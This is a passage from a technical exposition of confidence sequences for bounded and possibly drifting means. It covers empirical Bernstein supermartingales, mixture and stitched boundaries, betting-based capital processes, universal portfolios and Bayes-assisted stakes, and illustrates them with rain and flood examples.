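Given the past, X_i − X̂_i has expected value −δ_i, so the right-hand side has expected value 1 − λδ_i. Now multiply both sides by exp(λδ_i), which is known before the outcome. On the left, λ(X_i − X̂_i) + λδ_i is just λ(X_i − p_i). Therefore

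E[exp{λ(X_i − p_i) − ψ_E(λ)(X_i − X̂_i)²} | F_{i−1}] ≤ exp(λδ_i)(1 − λδ_i) ≤ 1

The last step uses 1 − x ≤ exp(−x), which holds for any value of δ_i. The first term still contains the true mean, as we want, and the second contains the guess instead.

Multiplying these factors over time gives, for each λ in [0, 1), the nonnegative supermartingale

exp{λS_t − ψ_E(λ)V̂_t}, with V̂_t = Σ_{i≤t}(X_i − X̂_i)²

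Here S_t is still ΣX_i − tμ_t, so the mean may drift in any way at all. Let u be a boundary that S_t ever reaches with probability at most α/2 when these processes are supermartingales, so that P(S_t ≥ u(V̂_t) for some t) ≤ α/2. Running the argument again with 1 − X_i and 1 − X̂_i leaves V̂_t unchanged and bounds −S_t. Together the two bounds give the confidence sequence

X̄_t ± u(V̂_t)/t

For observations in [a, b] one rescales to [0, 1] first and multiplies the half-width by b − a afterwards.

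According to Howard and colleagues, earlier proofs of empirical Bernstein bounds, published in 2009 and 2016, first bounded the sample mean in terms of the true variance, then bounded the true variance in terms of the sample variance, and split the permitted error between the two bounds. A single supermartingale instead relates S_t directly to V̂_t, so the error is split only between the two sides of the interval.

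The ordinary sample variance can't replace V̂_t here because it measures the outcomes' deviations from X̄_t, which depends on those same outcomes. The mean of the earlier outcomes is a valid guess. If the true mean is stable, learning it this way adds only seven or eight days' worth of variance over the first 1,000 days.

### Two choices of boundary

The first choice averages the supermartingales over λ, as the normal mixture did. Howard and colleagues give λ a density on [0, 1] proportional to

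(1 − λ)^(ρ−1) · exp{−ρ(1 − λ)}

so that 1 − λ has a gamma distribution cut off at 1. This shape suits the problem because exp{−ψ_E(λ)v} equals (1 − λ)^v · exp(λv), and the product is again a gamma curve. Write P(a, x) for the probability that a gamma variable with shape a and scale 1 is at most x. The average then equals

m(s, v) = [ρ^ρ / (Γ(ρ)P(ρ, ρ))] · Γ(v + ρ) · P(v + ρ, s + v + ρ) · exp(s + v) / (s + v + ρ)^(v+ρ)

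and u(v) is the value of s at which m(s, v) = 2/α. There is no formula for that s, but m increases with s, so a root-finder locates it at once. This is the gamma-exponential mixture. As before, ρ sets where the boundary is tightest, and V/8.2 remains a good rule at the 95% level. V now means the value of V̂_t the analyst expects at the time that matters most, so tuning requires a rough idea of the variance as well as the sample size.

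The second choice is a stitched boundary, built from straight lines in the same way as the known-range one. The lines become manageable after replacing ψ_E(λ) by the slightly larger λ²/(2(1 − λ)), and the price is an extra term outside the square root. With their standard settings, Howard and colleagues obtain a 95% interval with half-width

[1.7 · √(V(log log(2V) + 3.8)) + 3.4 · log log(2V) + 13] / t

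where V is V̂_t or 1, whichever is larger. It needs nothing beyond a pocket calculator. The constant 13 is a heavy burden while V̂_t is small, however, and some of it comes from a final simplification. Writing r = 1.4 · log log(2V) + 5.33, the unsimplified numerator is √(2.06Vr + 1.46r²) + 1.21r, which at V = 10 is a fifth smaller.

In the flood example, suppose long records suggest a guess of 0.01 every day. After 1,000 days with ten floods, V̂_t is 9.9. The gamma-exponential mixture with ρ = 6 gives an upper limit of 0.023 for μ_t, compared with 0.058 from the known-range mixture. The lower limit is still zero.

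The interval has positive width even if every outcome equals the guess. V̂_t then stays at zero, but the mixture with ρ = 6 still has a half-width of about 8.3/t. An event with a daily probability of, say, 1/t could easily fail to occur in t days, so no method can rule it out from the outcomes alone.

### Better forecasts, narrower intervals

In forecasting, the natural guess is the forecast itself. The interval covers μ_t at all times with the stated probability even if the forecaster is biased, careless or malicious, provided only that each forecast is recorded before the outcome. Anyone who could revise forecasts afterwards could reduce V̂_t to zero and invalidate the guarantee.

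Quality does affect the width. Given the past, the expected value of each term in V̂_t splits in two:

E[(X_i − X̂_i)² | F_{i−1}] = Var(X_i | F_{i−1}) + (X̂_i − p_i)²

V̂_t is roughly the sum of the conditional variances plus the sum of the squared differences between the guesses and the conditional means. For yes-or-no outcomes, V̂_t/t is the Brier score of the guesses, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

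A series with low variance and a shifting mean shows how much this can matter. Suppose the conditional mean is 0.3 for the first 500 days and 0.7 for the next 500, and each outcome falls 0.1 above or below it with equal probability. The target μ_1000 is then 0.5.

| Guess for each day | V̂_t at t = 1,000 | Half-width, gamma-exponential mixture (ρ = 6) | Half-width, closed stitched form |
|---|---|---|---|
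| The conditional mean itself | 10 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Yesterday's outcome | About 20 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Mean of all earlier outcomes | About 50 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| Always 0 | 300 | 0.059 | 0.089 |

The known-range mixture has a half-width of 0.048 here whatever the guess. An informed forecaster's guesses give an interval about a quarter as wide, while always guessing zero gives a wider interval than the known-range mixture, which ignores the variance. The usual default, the mean of all earlier outcomes, does poorly because it lags. It is near 0.3 on day 501 and reaches only 0.5 by day 1,000, and a constant guess of 0.5 would have done as well. When the mean drifts, a guess that discards old data is often better, and using yesterday's outcome as the guess discards all but one day. Howard and colleagues suggest basing guesses on trends, seasons, covariates or machine-learning models.

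Using a constant guess of 1/2 protects against very bad guesses. No term can then exceed 1/4, so V̂_t can never exceed t/4, the value that the known-range methods use from the start. For rain outcomes, V̂_t equals t/4 exactly. At t = 1,000, the gamma-exponential mixture tuned for that value has a half-width of 0.051, against 0.048 for the known-range mixture, so an analyst who gains nothing from the empirical method gets an interval about 6% wider.

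For rain, a better forecast often narrows the interval only modestly, because the outcomes themselves are noisy. If the probability of rain is 0.32 every day, the conditional variances add up to about 218 over 1,000 days. Always forecasting 0.38 instead of 0.32 adds only 3.6 to that sum. The interval shrinks noticeably only when the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

The first section's example, in which weather fronts make the probability of rain either 0.9 or 0.1, is such a case. Guessing 0.5 every day gives V̂_t = 250 after 1,000 days. Guessing from radar gives about 90, which reduces the half-width from 0.054 to 0.032, again with ρ = 6. But the radar guess is predictable only if the record includes the radar data, so the narrower interval covers the μ_t of the better-informed observer who has that data. This μ_t changes with the number of fronts.

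When an interval is used to check a forecaster for bias, that forecaster's own predictions may be a poor choice of guess, because bad predictions widen the interval and make the bias harder to detect. Any other predictable series, such as a rival's forecasts, gives equally valid intervals for the same record, and those intervals may be narrower.

The same device helps estimate a treatment effect from a randomized experiment. Howard and colleagues predict how each person would fare with and without treatment. If a fair coin decides who gets treated, each person adds to V̂_t four times the squared error in predicting their observed outcome. Accurate predictions therefore narrow the interval, which isn't biased even if the predictions are poor.

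### Swapping the two variables

In the supermartingales above, λ appears inside ψ_E, which makes averaging over λ awkward and leaves the gamma-exponential mixture without a formula for its width. Chugg and Ramdas asked whether λ and ξ could swap roles in Fan's inequality. If the forecast error took the role of λ, then ψ_E would apply to the data, and the free parameter would appear only as ξ and ξ². The normal mixture was easy to integrate because its exponent was also quadratic in the free parameter.

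Forecast errors can be negative, and Fan's inequality requires λ ≥ 0. The repair is a lemma: for every λ in (−1, 1) and every ξ in [−1, 1],

exp{λξ − ψ_E(|λ|)ξ²} ≤ 1 + λξ

If λ ≥ 0, this is Fan's inequality. If λ < 0, we apply Fan's inequality to −λ and −ξ, since −λ lies in (0, 1) and −ξ is at least −1. Changing both signs leaves λξ and ξ² the same, so the result is the inequality we wanted. The condition −ξ ≥ −1 is why ξ now has an upper limit of 1 as well.

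The guess enters as before. Put λ = X_i − X̂_i, take expectations given the past, and multiply by exp(ξδ_i):

E[exp{ξ(X_i − p_i) − ξ²ψ_E(|X_i − X̂_i|)} | F_{i−1}] ≤ exp(ξδ_i)(1 − ξδ_i) ≤ 1

With D_t = Σ_{i≤t} ψ_E(|X_i − X̂_i|), the process exp{ξS_t − ξ²D_t} is a nonnegative supermartingale for every fixed ξ in [−1, 1].

Chugg and Ramdas average it over a normal distribution for ξ with mean 0 and standard deviation κ, cut off at −1 and 1. Let Z be the probability that such a normal variable falls between −1 and 1 before the cut, and let U_t = 1/(2κ²) + D_t. The average is

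[1/(κZ√(2π))] · ∫ exp(ξS_t − ξ²U_t) dξ, with ξ running from −1 to 1

The candidate means for which this stays below 1/α already form a confidence sequence that is valid from the first observation and never empty. Bisection gives its limits.

We can get a formula by completing the square, which turns the integrand into exp{S_t²/(4U_t)} times a normal curve centred at S_t/(2U_t) with variance 1/(2U_t). The area under this curve over the whole line is √(π/U_t). As long as |S_t| is below U_t, the curve's centre is within 1/2 of zero, so both cut-off points are at least 1/2 from the centre and at least a fraction 1 − exp(−U_t/4) of the area lies between them. Replacing the integral with the resulting lower bound and solving for S_t gives an interval slightly wider than the exact one.

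### The theorem in full

Suppose every X_i lies in [0, 1], every guess X̂_i is predictable and lies in [0, 1), and the analyst fixes κ > 0 and α in (0, 1) beforehand. The observations may depend on one another, and their conditional means may change freely. Let t₀ be the first time at which

√(π/U_t) · (exp(U_t/4) − 1/2) ≥ κZ√(2π)/α

Then, with probability at least 1 − α, μ_t lies within W_t of X̄_t at every t ≥ t₀, where

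W_t = (2/t) · √(U_t · (ℓ_t + ½ log(2U_t)))

ℓ_t = log[(κZ/α) / (1 − exp(−U_t/4))]

If the conditional mean happens to be constant, the intersection of the intervals from t₀ onwards is valid too.

The area argument needs every candidate with |S_t| ≥ U_t to be excluded already, and the starting condition guarantees this. The proof strictly requires subtracting a further ½exp(−2U_t) inside the bracket, which the published condition omits. At the recommended κ of 0.25, U_t is never below 8 and the missing term is smaller than one ten-millionth. With a very large κ the omission would matter, because a tiny U_t could then satisfy the published condition before the bound is valid.

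Chugg and Ramdas report that t₀ is often below 100. With κ = 0.25 and α = 0.05, U_t has to reach about 13.04, so D_t has to reach 5.04. If every coin toss is guessed at 1/2, D_t reaches that level on the 27th toss. A quiet series takes far longer. In the example with outcomes 0.1 from their conditional mean, D_t grows by only 0.0054 a day for a perfect guesser and doesn't reach 5.04 until day 940. The exact interval can be used until then. Choosing κ = 0.2 avoids the wait, because U_t then starts at 12.5, which already meets the condition. On day 1,000, the perfect guesser's half-width is 0.015 with κ = 0.2 and 0.013 with κ = 0.25.

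The effect of κ on the width is otherwise hard to predict. In the experiments, small values of κ gave the narrowest intervals for some distributions but not for others.

### Why the interval follows a drifting mean

Both constructions apply the same λ or ξ to every observation within each supermartingale and average over its value only at the end. The sum of ξ(X_i − p_i) is then ξ(ΣX_i − tμ_t), in which every day has equal weight. The interval's target is therefore the unweighted average of the conditional means, and its centre is the unweighted sample mean. In Chugg and Ramdas's version, the average over ξ depends on the size of S_t but not its sign, so the interval extends equally far on both sides.

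If the parameter ξ changed from day to day, the exponent would contain Σξ_i p_i, a weighted sum from which one can't recover μ_t. The closed-form interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas uses such weights, so it needs a constant mean. Chugg and Ramdas also tried choosing a new ξ each day and found that this performed worse in their setting, even when the mean was constant.

They tested the difference on two drifting series of yes-or-no outcomes. In one, the probability of a yes was 0.8 for roughly the first 1,000 of about 10,000 observations and 0.2 for the rest. In the other, it rose and fell in waves. Their interval and that of Howard and colleagues tracked μ_t in both series, while the weighted interval stopped tracking it. Theirs was narrower than Howard and colleagues' early on, but later the two were almost indistinguishable.

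### The price of a confident mistake

The swap changes how much large errors count. An error of size e adds e² to V̂_t and ψ_E(e) to D_t. The value of e² is never more than 1, but ψ_E(e), which is close to e²/2 for small errors, has no upper limit. When the guess gave probability q to the yes-or-no outcome that occurred, D_t increases by −log q − (1 − q). This increase grows much like the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasters for calling an event nearly impossible before it happens.

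In the drifting series, the two methods hardly differ when the guesses are sensible. With κ = 0.25, Chugg and Ramdas's half-width at t = 1,000 is 0.013 for the perfect guess and 0.025 for the mean of earlier outcomes, the same as for the gamma-exponential mixture. With the guess stuck at 0, it is 0.079, compared with 0.059 for the mixture. Chugg and Ramdas's method does worse still on floods, because each flood adds 3.6 to D_t even though a guess of 0.01 is almost exactly right. After ten floods in 1,000 days, its upper limit is 0.036, compared with 0.023 for the mixture.

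A forecast of exactly 0 followed by rain makes D_t infinite, and the interval then gives no information about μ_t for the rest of the series. The theorem's conditions permit such a guess, so someone who uses published forecasts should first move them away from the extremes, for example into the range 0.01 to 0.99. This adjustment uses only the forecast, so the guess remains predictable. No adjustment is necessary for V̂_t, because the same error adds only 1 to it.

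## Intervals from betting against each candidate mean

Each exponential factor in the last two sections contains a penalty term that keeps its expected value at or below 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead multiply linear factors, each the result of a bet, with no exponential or penalty. The resulting intervals can be much narrower when outcomes vary little or lie mostly near one end of the range, but the proof requires a constant conditional mean.

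### The capital process

For each candidate m between 0 and 1, a gambler opens an account with one dollar and bets that the mean is not m. Before round i the gambler chooses a stake λ_i(m), using only what is known by then. When X_i arrives, it multiplies the account by 1 + λ_i(m)(X_i − m). After t rounds the account holds

K_t(m) = Π_{i≤t} (1 + λ_i(m)(X_i − m))

A positive stake wins when the outcome is above m, and a negative stake wins when it is below. The account must never go negative. The worst outcome is 0 for a positive stake and 1 for a negative one, so the permitted range is

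−1/(1 − m) ≤ λ_i(m) ≤ 1/m

A stake at either end risks the whole account. The confidence set after t rounds consists of every m with K_t(m) < 1/α.

Ryu and Bhatt (2024), in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, describe the same game as a race between two horses. The gambler puts a share b of the account on a horse that pays X_i/m per dollar and the rest on one that pays (1 − X_i)/(1 − m). This is the bet above with λ = (b − m)/(m(1 − m)). For rain outcomes, b is the forecast probability of rain, and the account is multiplied by b/m on a wet day and by (1 − b)/(1 − m) on a dry one. The fifty-fifty alternative in the first section is the case b = 1/2. The logarithm of K_t(m) is therefore the amount by which the gambler's forecasts beat a constant forecast of m on the logarithmic score, and the interval excludes m once this amount reaches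 log(1/α).

The expected factor given the past is 1 + λ_i(m)(p_i − m), where p_i is again the conditional mean of X_i. If every p_i equals m, this factor is 1 for any stake, so K_t(m) is a martingale. If some p_i differs from m, any nonzero stake in that round makes the expected factor differ from 1. With a fixed nonzero stake strictly inside the permitted range, the capital is therefore a martingale exactly when every p_i equals m.

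Suppose the outcomes are daily scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the gambler chooses the following stakes against m = 0.2 and m = 0.7.

| Round | Outcome | Stake against 0.2 | Capital | Stake against 0.7 | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.70 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 3.06 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 8.57 | 0.5 | 1.13 |

In round 2, the factor against 0.2 is 1 + 2 · (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.8, and the factor against 0.7 is 1 + 1 · (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.9. Neither account has reached 20, so both candidates remain in the 95% set. If the gambler now stakes 4 against 0.2 and the next outcome is 0.8, that account rises to 29.1, which is above 20, so 0.2 leaves the set. If the outcome is 0 instead, the account falls to 1.7.

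### Why no other factor does better

The gambler loses money on average in a supermartingale that isn't a martingale, even when m is the true mean. Suppose each outcome is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability and m = 0.5. The known-range line tuned to 100 observations has λ = 0.54, and its expected capital at m = 0.5 falls from one dollar to about three cents by round 100, whereas a fair bet would keep it at one dollar. This loss weakens the evidence the method can gather against false candidates.

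A short argument shows that nothing improves on a bet. Let f be any nonnegative factor whose expected value is at most 1 for every distribution on [0, 1] with mean m. Take a point x below m and a point y above it. Only one distribution on these two points has mean m, and applying the condition to it gives, after rearranging,

(f(y) − 1)/(y − m) ≤ (1 − f(x))/(m − x)

Every value of the left-hand side is therefore at most every value of the right-hand side, so some number λ lies between them. For that λ, f(z) ≤ 1 + λ(z − m) at every outcome z. So for any proposed factor, some bet multiplies the capital by at least as much at every outcome. Eugenio Clerico proved in 2025 that betting is optimal in this sense among methods that build confidence sequences from round-by-round tests of this kind. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas had earlier shown that every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, for the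 hypothesis of a constant mean m, is a capital process for some choice of stakes.

These results concern the form of the factor and do not determine which λ to use. A poor choice of λ can make a betting interval wider than an exponential one.

### Choosing the stake

Capital is a product of factors, so its long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. In 1956, John Kelly proposed that a gambler should maximize the expected logarithm of each factor. In the rain example, the best b is the true probability of rain.

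Suppose it rains with probability 0.32 every day and the candidate mean is 0.38. With Kelly's stake of −0.255, the logarithm of the capital grows by 0.0078 a day on average, and the capital reaches 20 after roughly 383 days. Doubling the stake makes the expected capital grow faster because of a few very lucky sequences of days, but the logarithm of the capital now falls by 0.0011 a day on average, so the capital almost certainly shrinks towards zero.

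For independent draws from one distribution, the best growth rate equals KL_inf, the smallest relative entropy between the true distribution and any distribution on [0, 1] with mean m. When α is small, no test can reject m in many fewer than log(1/α)/KL_inf observations on average. *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* studies a test based on KL_inf that reaches this lower bound, including the constant, as α tends to zero. It shows that the test's stopping time is approximately normal in the same limit.

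The true distribution is unknown, so a practical rule has to learn from the past. One that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call GRAPA uses the stake that would have maximized the logarithm of the capital on all earlier outcomes. It performs very well but is slow, because it needs a numerical search in every round for every candidate. Replacing log(1 + y) by y − y²/2 gives a quick approximation,

λ ≈ (μ − m) / (σ² + (μ − m)²)

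with the mean μ and variance σ² estimated from the past. The gambler bets more when the estimated mean is far from m, and more still when the outcomes vary little. Both rules can produce a set with a gap in it, although the authors had to search for an example and found one only at a threshold below 1, which no confidence set uses. For such cases, *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) defines the width as the length of the smallest interval that contains the set.

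Their recommended stake does not depend on m. The candidates that matter most lie near the edge of the interval, where the gap μ − m is about σ√(2 log(2/α)/t). Putting that gap into the approximation and ignoring its square gives √(2 log(2/α)/(σ²t)). The plug-in stake uses an estimated variance and adds a logarithm, which makes the stakes shrink slightly faster and the interval narrow at a better rate:

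λ̃_t = √(2 log(2/α) / (σ̂²_{t−1} · t · log(t + 1)))

The estimates are

μ̂_t = (1/2 + Σ_{i≤t} X_i)/(t + 1) and σ̂²_t = (1/4 + Σ_{i≤t}(X_i − μ̂_i)²)/(t + 1)

The extra 1/2 and 1/4 give the gambler starting values for round 1. With α = 0.05, the stake at t = 1,000 is about 0.065 for tosses of a fair coin and about 0.47 for the draws with standard deviation 0.068 from the section on known ranges.

The formula's early stakes often exceed the allowed limit. In the first round it gives 6.5, while the limit against m = 0.5 is 2. The gambler therefore stakes at most c/m, with c equal to 1/2 or 3/4, which limits the loss in any round to a fraction c of the account. A bad estimate of the variance reduces the gambler's winnings but can't invalidate the interval, because the stake is still predictable.

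### Betting both ways

The plug-in stake has a size but no direction. The hedged method divides each dollar between two accounts, usually equally. One always bets that the mean is above m and the other that it is below:

K⁺_t(m) = Π_{i≤t} (1 + min(λ̃_i, c/m)(X_i − m))

K⁻_t(m) = Π_{i≤t} (1 − min(λ̃_i, c/(1 − m))(X_i − m))

The interval excludes a candidate mean m when either product reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 95% level. When that happens, the average of the two products is at least 1/α. This average is a martingale if m is the true mean, so the guarantee follows from Ville's inequality.

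The result is always an interval. When the cap does not bind, each factor of K⁺ is 1 + λ̃_i(X_i − m), which falls as m rises. When the cap binds, the factor is 1 − c + cX_i/m, which also never rises with m. Since the factors are nonnegative, their product never rises with m either, so the candidates that K⁺ does not reject are all those above some lower limit. Similarly, those that K⁻ does not reject are all those below some upper limit. This argument relies on λ̃_i being the same for every candidate, whereas GRAPA's stakes vary with the candidate.

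One could exclude m as soon as the average of the two products reaches 1/α. The resulting set is never larger, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found the gain negligible, because one product is usually much larger than the other. The lower and upper limits need not be equally far from the sample mean, which helps when the data are skewed.

### The exponential relative

The same plug-in stakes also give an empirical Bernstein interval with a formula. Take the exponential process with a predictable guess X̂_i from the previous section, but let λ change from round to round:

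exp{Σλ_i(X_i − m) − Σψ_E(λ_i)(X_i − X̂_i)²}

Its logarithm is linear in m, so we can solve for the limits directly. The centre and half-width are

Σλ_i X_i / Σλ_i and [log(2/α) + Σψ_E(λ_i)(X_i − X̂_i)²] / Σλ_i

where every sum runs over i ≤ t, λ_i is the smaller of λ̃_i and c, and X̂_i is μ̂_{i−1}. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found this interval about as wide as the gamma-exponential mixture and more than 500 times faster to compute. In their simulations the hedged interval was narrower than both. By Fan's inequality, a bet pays at least as much as the exponential factor with the same λ when the guess is m itself. Bets may also exceed 1, up to 1/m, whereas λ must stay below 1 in the exponential version.

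The centre is a weighted mean that gives the most weight to the earliest outcomes, when the stakes were largest. Such weights require a constant mean, as we saw in the previous section. If the probability of an event is 0.8 for the first 1,000 days and 0.2 for the next 9,000, and c = 1/2, the first tenth of the data gets more than a third of the weight. The interval is centred near 0.42 with a half-width of about 0.02, so it excludes μ_t, which is 0.26. Chugg and Ramdas show that even when the mean is constant, their interval, which uses the unweighted sample mean, is eventually narrower than this one.

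### Universal portfolios

A gambler can avoid estimating a good stake by dividing the dollar among all constant values of b and never moving money between them. Thomas Cover devised this strategy, the universal portfolio, for investing in stocks. Orabona and Jun (2022), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, use it with weights proportional to 1/√(b(1 − b)), which put more of the dollar on values near 0 and 1.

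The strategy's regret is the logarithm of the best constant bettor's capital minus the logarithm of its own. For any sequence of outcomes at all, the regret after t rounds is at most

log(√π · Γ(t + 1)/Γ(t + 1/2))

or about ½ log(πt), which is 4.0 at t = 1,000. No strategy could improve this worst-case figure by more than 0.92. The analyst therefore doesn't have to simulate any bets. It is enough to find the best constant stake in hindsight for each candidate, subtract the regret from the logarithm of its capital, and compare the result with log(1/α).

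For yes-or-no outcomes the capital has a formula. If S of the first t outcomes are 1,

K_t(m) = Γ(S + 1/2)Γ(t − S + 1/2) / (π · Γ(t + 1) · m^S · (1 − m)^(t−S))

After 320 wet days in 1,000, the 95% betting interval runs from 0.268 to 0.375. The known-range mixture, tuned to that sample size, gave 0.272 to 0.368, so betting has no advantage here. After ten floods in 1,000 days, the universal portfolio gives 0.0024 to 0.026, compared with 0 to 0.058 from the known-range mixture. The betting interval excludes zero after the first flood, because a gambler betting against m = 0 with any money on a flood becomes infinitely rich when one occurs.

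The interval also excludes some candidate means after the first outcome. If that outcome is 1, the capital is 1/(2m), which reaches 20 at m = 0.025, so the interval has length 0.975. Orabona and Jun prove that the length never exceeds 1 − α/2. For comparison, the exact binomial interval for one planned observation has length 1 − α.

Outcomes strictly between 0 and 1 help the gambler further. The best constant bettor always has at least as much capital as it would with yes-or-no outcomes of the same average, and can have far more. For the draws with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.068, the logarithm of its capital grows about 41 times as fast against candidates close to the true mean as it would for an event with probability 0.25.

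The universal portfolio's capital does not depend on the order of the outcomes, whereas with plug-in stakes, reordering them can change the interval. Ryu and Bhatt prove that the confidence set from the portfolio, or from any other mixture of constant bettors, is always an interval that contains the sample mean. The drawback is that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, computing the exact capital in round t takes a number of steps proportional to t. Both papers give approximations that take a constant number of steps per round.

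### Stakes from a Bayesian forecast

An analyst can use prior knowledge about the outcomes to bet better. Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron (2026), in *Asymptotically Log-Optimal Bayes-Assisted Confidence Sequences for Bounded Means*, compute a predictive distribution for the next outcome from a prior and the past data. For each candidate mean, they choose the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of the factor under that distribution. They limit the stake to 95% of its permitted maximum.

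The prior affects only the stakes. If it is wrong, the gambler bets badly and the interval is wider, but the capital from betting against the true mean is still a martingale, so coverage holds. A Bayesian credible interval has a weaker guarantee because it depends on the model being right.

If the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and the predictive distribution converges to it, the logarithm of the capital grows at the same average rate as it would for a gambler who knew the distribution and faced the same 95% limit. A wrong parametric model may never converge to the true distribution, so Kilian and colleagues mix it with the record of past outcomes. After n observations the model has weight κ/(κ + n) and the past outcomes share the rest. With κ = 10, the model has half the weight after ten observations and 1% after 990. With κ = 0, the method is GRAPA. They also offer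 versions that need a prior only for the mean.

The universal portfolio fits the same description when each day's outcome is rain or no rain. A Bayesian who starts with the weights above forecasts rain on day t with probability (S + 1/2)/t, where S is the number of wet days before day t. Using that forecast as b every day gives exactly the same capital as the universal portfolio.

One experiment compared four language models to find the best at sorting lists of 20 numbers, using 90% confidence sequences to decide when to stop. The priors came from tests on shorter lists. The best Bayes-assisted method needed 85 model calls on average, compared with 98 for GRAPA, which uses only past outcomes. The Bayes-assisted method stopped earlier in 35 of 50 repetitions. In a comparison of two question-answering systems, a prior centred on zero prediction error reduced the average number of labelled examples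 from 65 to 53. These savings are useful but moderate, and to get them the analyst must evaluate the bets on a grid of candidate means (500 in the experiments) and accept that the resulting set may not be an interval.

### A sample size fixed in advance

If the analyst will look only once, after n observations, the stakes can be chosen for that time alone. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas then set the stake to √(2 log(2/α)/(n σ̂²_{t−1})), without the extra logarithm. STaR-Bets, which Václav Voráček and Francesco Orabona presented at NeurIPS in 2025, recalculates the stake before each round from the growth still needed to reach the target and the number of rounds left.

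Suppose the outcomes have variance 1/4, n = 1,000, and a gambler starts with one dollar and a target of 40. The opening stake is √(2 log 40/250), or 0.17. Halfway through, a gambler with four dollars needs another factor of 10 in 500 rounds, which calls for a stake of 0.19. A gambler with 50 cents needs a factor of 80 and stakes 0.26. A gambler who has reached the target stops betting. Raising the stake after losses makes sense here because money left over after round n is worthless, though it would be unwise in a game without an end. Voráček and Orabona prove that the width of their interval is optimal up to a factor that tends to 1 as n grows.

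### Betting when the mean drifts

Suppose the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 with certainty, so that each conditional mean equals its outcome. A gambler bets against m = 1/2 with a stake of 1 on odd rounds and nothing on even rounds. This is legitimate because the stake depends only on the round number. Each odd round multiplies the account by 1.5, so after the eighth odd round it is 1.5⁸ = 25.6, above the threshold of 20 for excluding m from the 95% set. At t = 16 the running mean is exactly 1/2, but the set has already excluded that value.

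The problem remains when the outcomes are random. If the probability of rain alternates between 0.2 and 0.6, a gambler who knows the pattern and uses Kelly's stakes excludes the correct average, 0.4, after about 35 days. Betting tests whether anyone can forecast better than the constant m. A good forecaster of changing weather does better than even the correct average, so better stakes make the interval exclude that average sooner.

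Constant stakes avoid this. Suppose the running mean never exceeds m, fix a λ from 0 up to but not including 1/m, and use it in every round. K_t(m) may not be a supermartingale, but it never exceeds the process

N_t = Π_{i≤t} (1 + λ(X_i − m)) / (1 + λ(p_i − m))

which is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, because the denominator is the expected value of the numerator given the past. To compare the two, note that K_t(m) is N_t times the product of the denominators. A geometric mean is never more than the arithmetic mean, so

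Π_{i≤t} (1 + λ(p_i − m)) ≤ (1 + λ(μ_t − m))^t ≤ 1

The last step uses μ_t ≤ m and λ ≥ 0. Hence K_t(m) ≤ N_t at every t, so the expected value of K_t(m) is at most 1 at any stopping time. This makes K_t(m) an e-process for the hypothesis that the running mean never exceeds m. Ryu and Bhatt prove a similar fact about the outcomes themselves, that a bettor who makes the same bet every round cannot have made money against the sample mean.

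In the alternating example, a constant stake of 1 multiplies the account by 1.5 · 0.5 = 0.75 every two rounds, leaving ten cents at t = 16. The constant-stake condition is essential. If the sequence starts with 0 instead of 1, its running mean never exceeds 1/2, yet a gambler who bets only on even rounds reaches 25.6.

With a small change, this argument gives limits for a drifting μ_t. Fix γ > 0 and use the constant stake γ/(1 + γm) against each m. The factor becomes (1 + γX_i)/(1 + γm), and the dominating martingale becomes the product of (1 + γX_i)/(1 + γp_i), which is the same for every candidate. A single use of Ville's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − α/2, for every t,

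μ_t > [(α/2 · Π_{i≤t}(1 + γX_i))^(1/t) − 1] / γ

Applying the same bound to 1 − X_i gives an upper limit. The table compares 95% intervals after 1,000 days. The last row uses γ = 0.2 for both limits for rain, and γ = 1.7 for the lower limit and 1.1 for the upper limit for floods. These values suit the example's sample size and frequencies, and the analyst would have to choose them before seeing the data.

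| Method | 320 wet days | Ten floods | Does the proof allow drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-range mixture, ρ = 31.5 | 0.272 to 0.368 | 0 to 0.058 | Yes |
| Universal portfolio | 0.268 to 0.375 | 0.0024 to 0.026 | No |
| Constant γ | 0.281 to 0.361 | 0.0037 to 0.021 | Yes |

The interval in the last row, like the straight line from the section on known ranges, works best at one sample size, and its width never shrinks to zero.

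Waudby-Smith and Ramdas simulate data whose variance changes but whose mean stays at 1/2, so the simulation does not test a drifting mean. The first 250 outcomes, or 2,500 in a second version, had variance 0.012, and all later ones were fair coin tosses, with variance 0.25. This design was meant to trick the gambler into betting for the wrong variance. The hedged interval was narrow at first and then shrank more slowly, but it remained much narrower than the plug-in Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals. A change in variance can therefore slow the narrowing, but the guarantee still holds because every conditional mean is 1/2.

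### Intersecting past intervals

Intersecting past intervals is safe only when the mean is constant, as we saw in the first section. Many betting methods do this automatically, and their proofs already assume a constant mean. In Orabona and Jun's main algorithm, the lower limit never falls and the upper limit never rises. Ryu and Bhatt permanently drop any candidate once its account reaches 1/α.

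The known-range mixture's interval can follow a drifting mean, but it would lose that ability if it were intersected with all earlier intervals. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.1 for 500 days and 0.5 for the next 500, and the observed frequencies match. The upper limit is 0.169 on day 500, but by day 1,000 μ_t is 0.3 and the interval is 0.252 to 0.348, so the intersection is empty. If the mean were constant, the probability of an empty intersection would be at most 5%, so an empty intersection is evidence that the mean has changed.

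## Targets with no known range

Storm damage, insurance claims and squared errors in rainfall forecasts have no natural upper limit. We can't rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, so the methods of the last three sections don't apply directly. The analyst has to either replace the known range with another assumption or accept less than an exact two-sided interval for μ_t.

### What a rare huge value can hide

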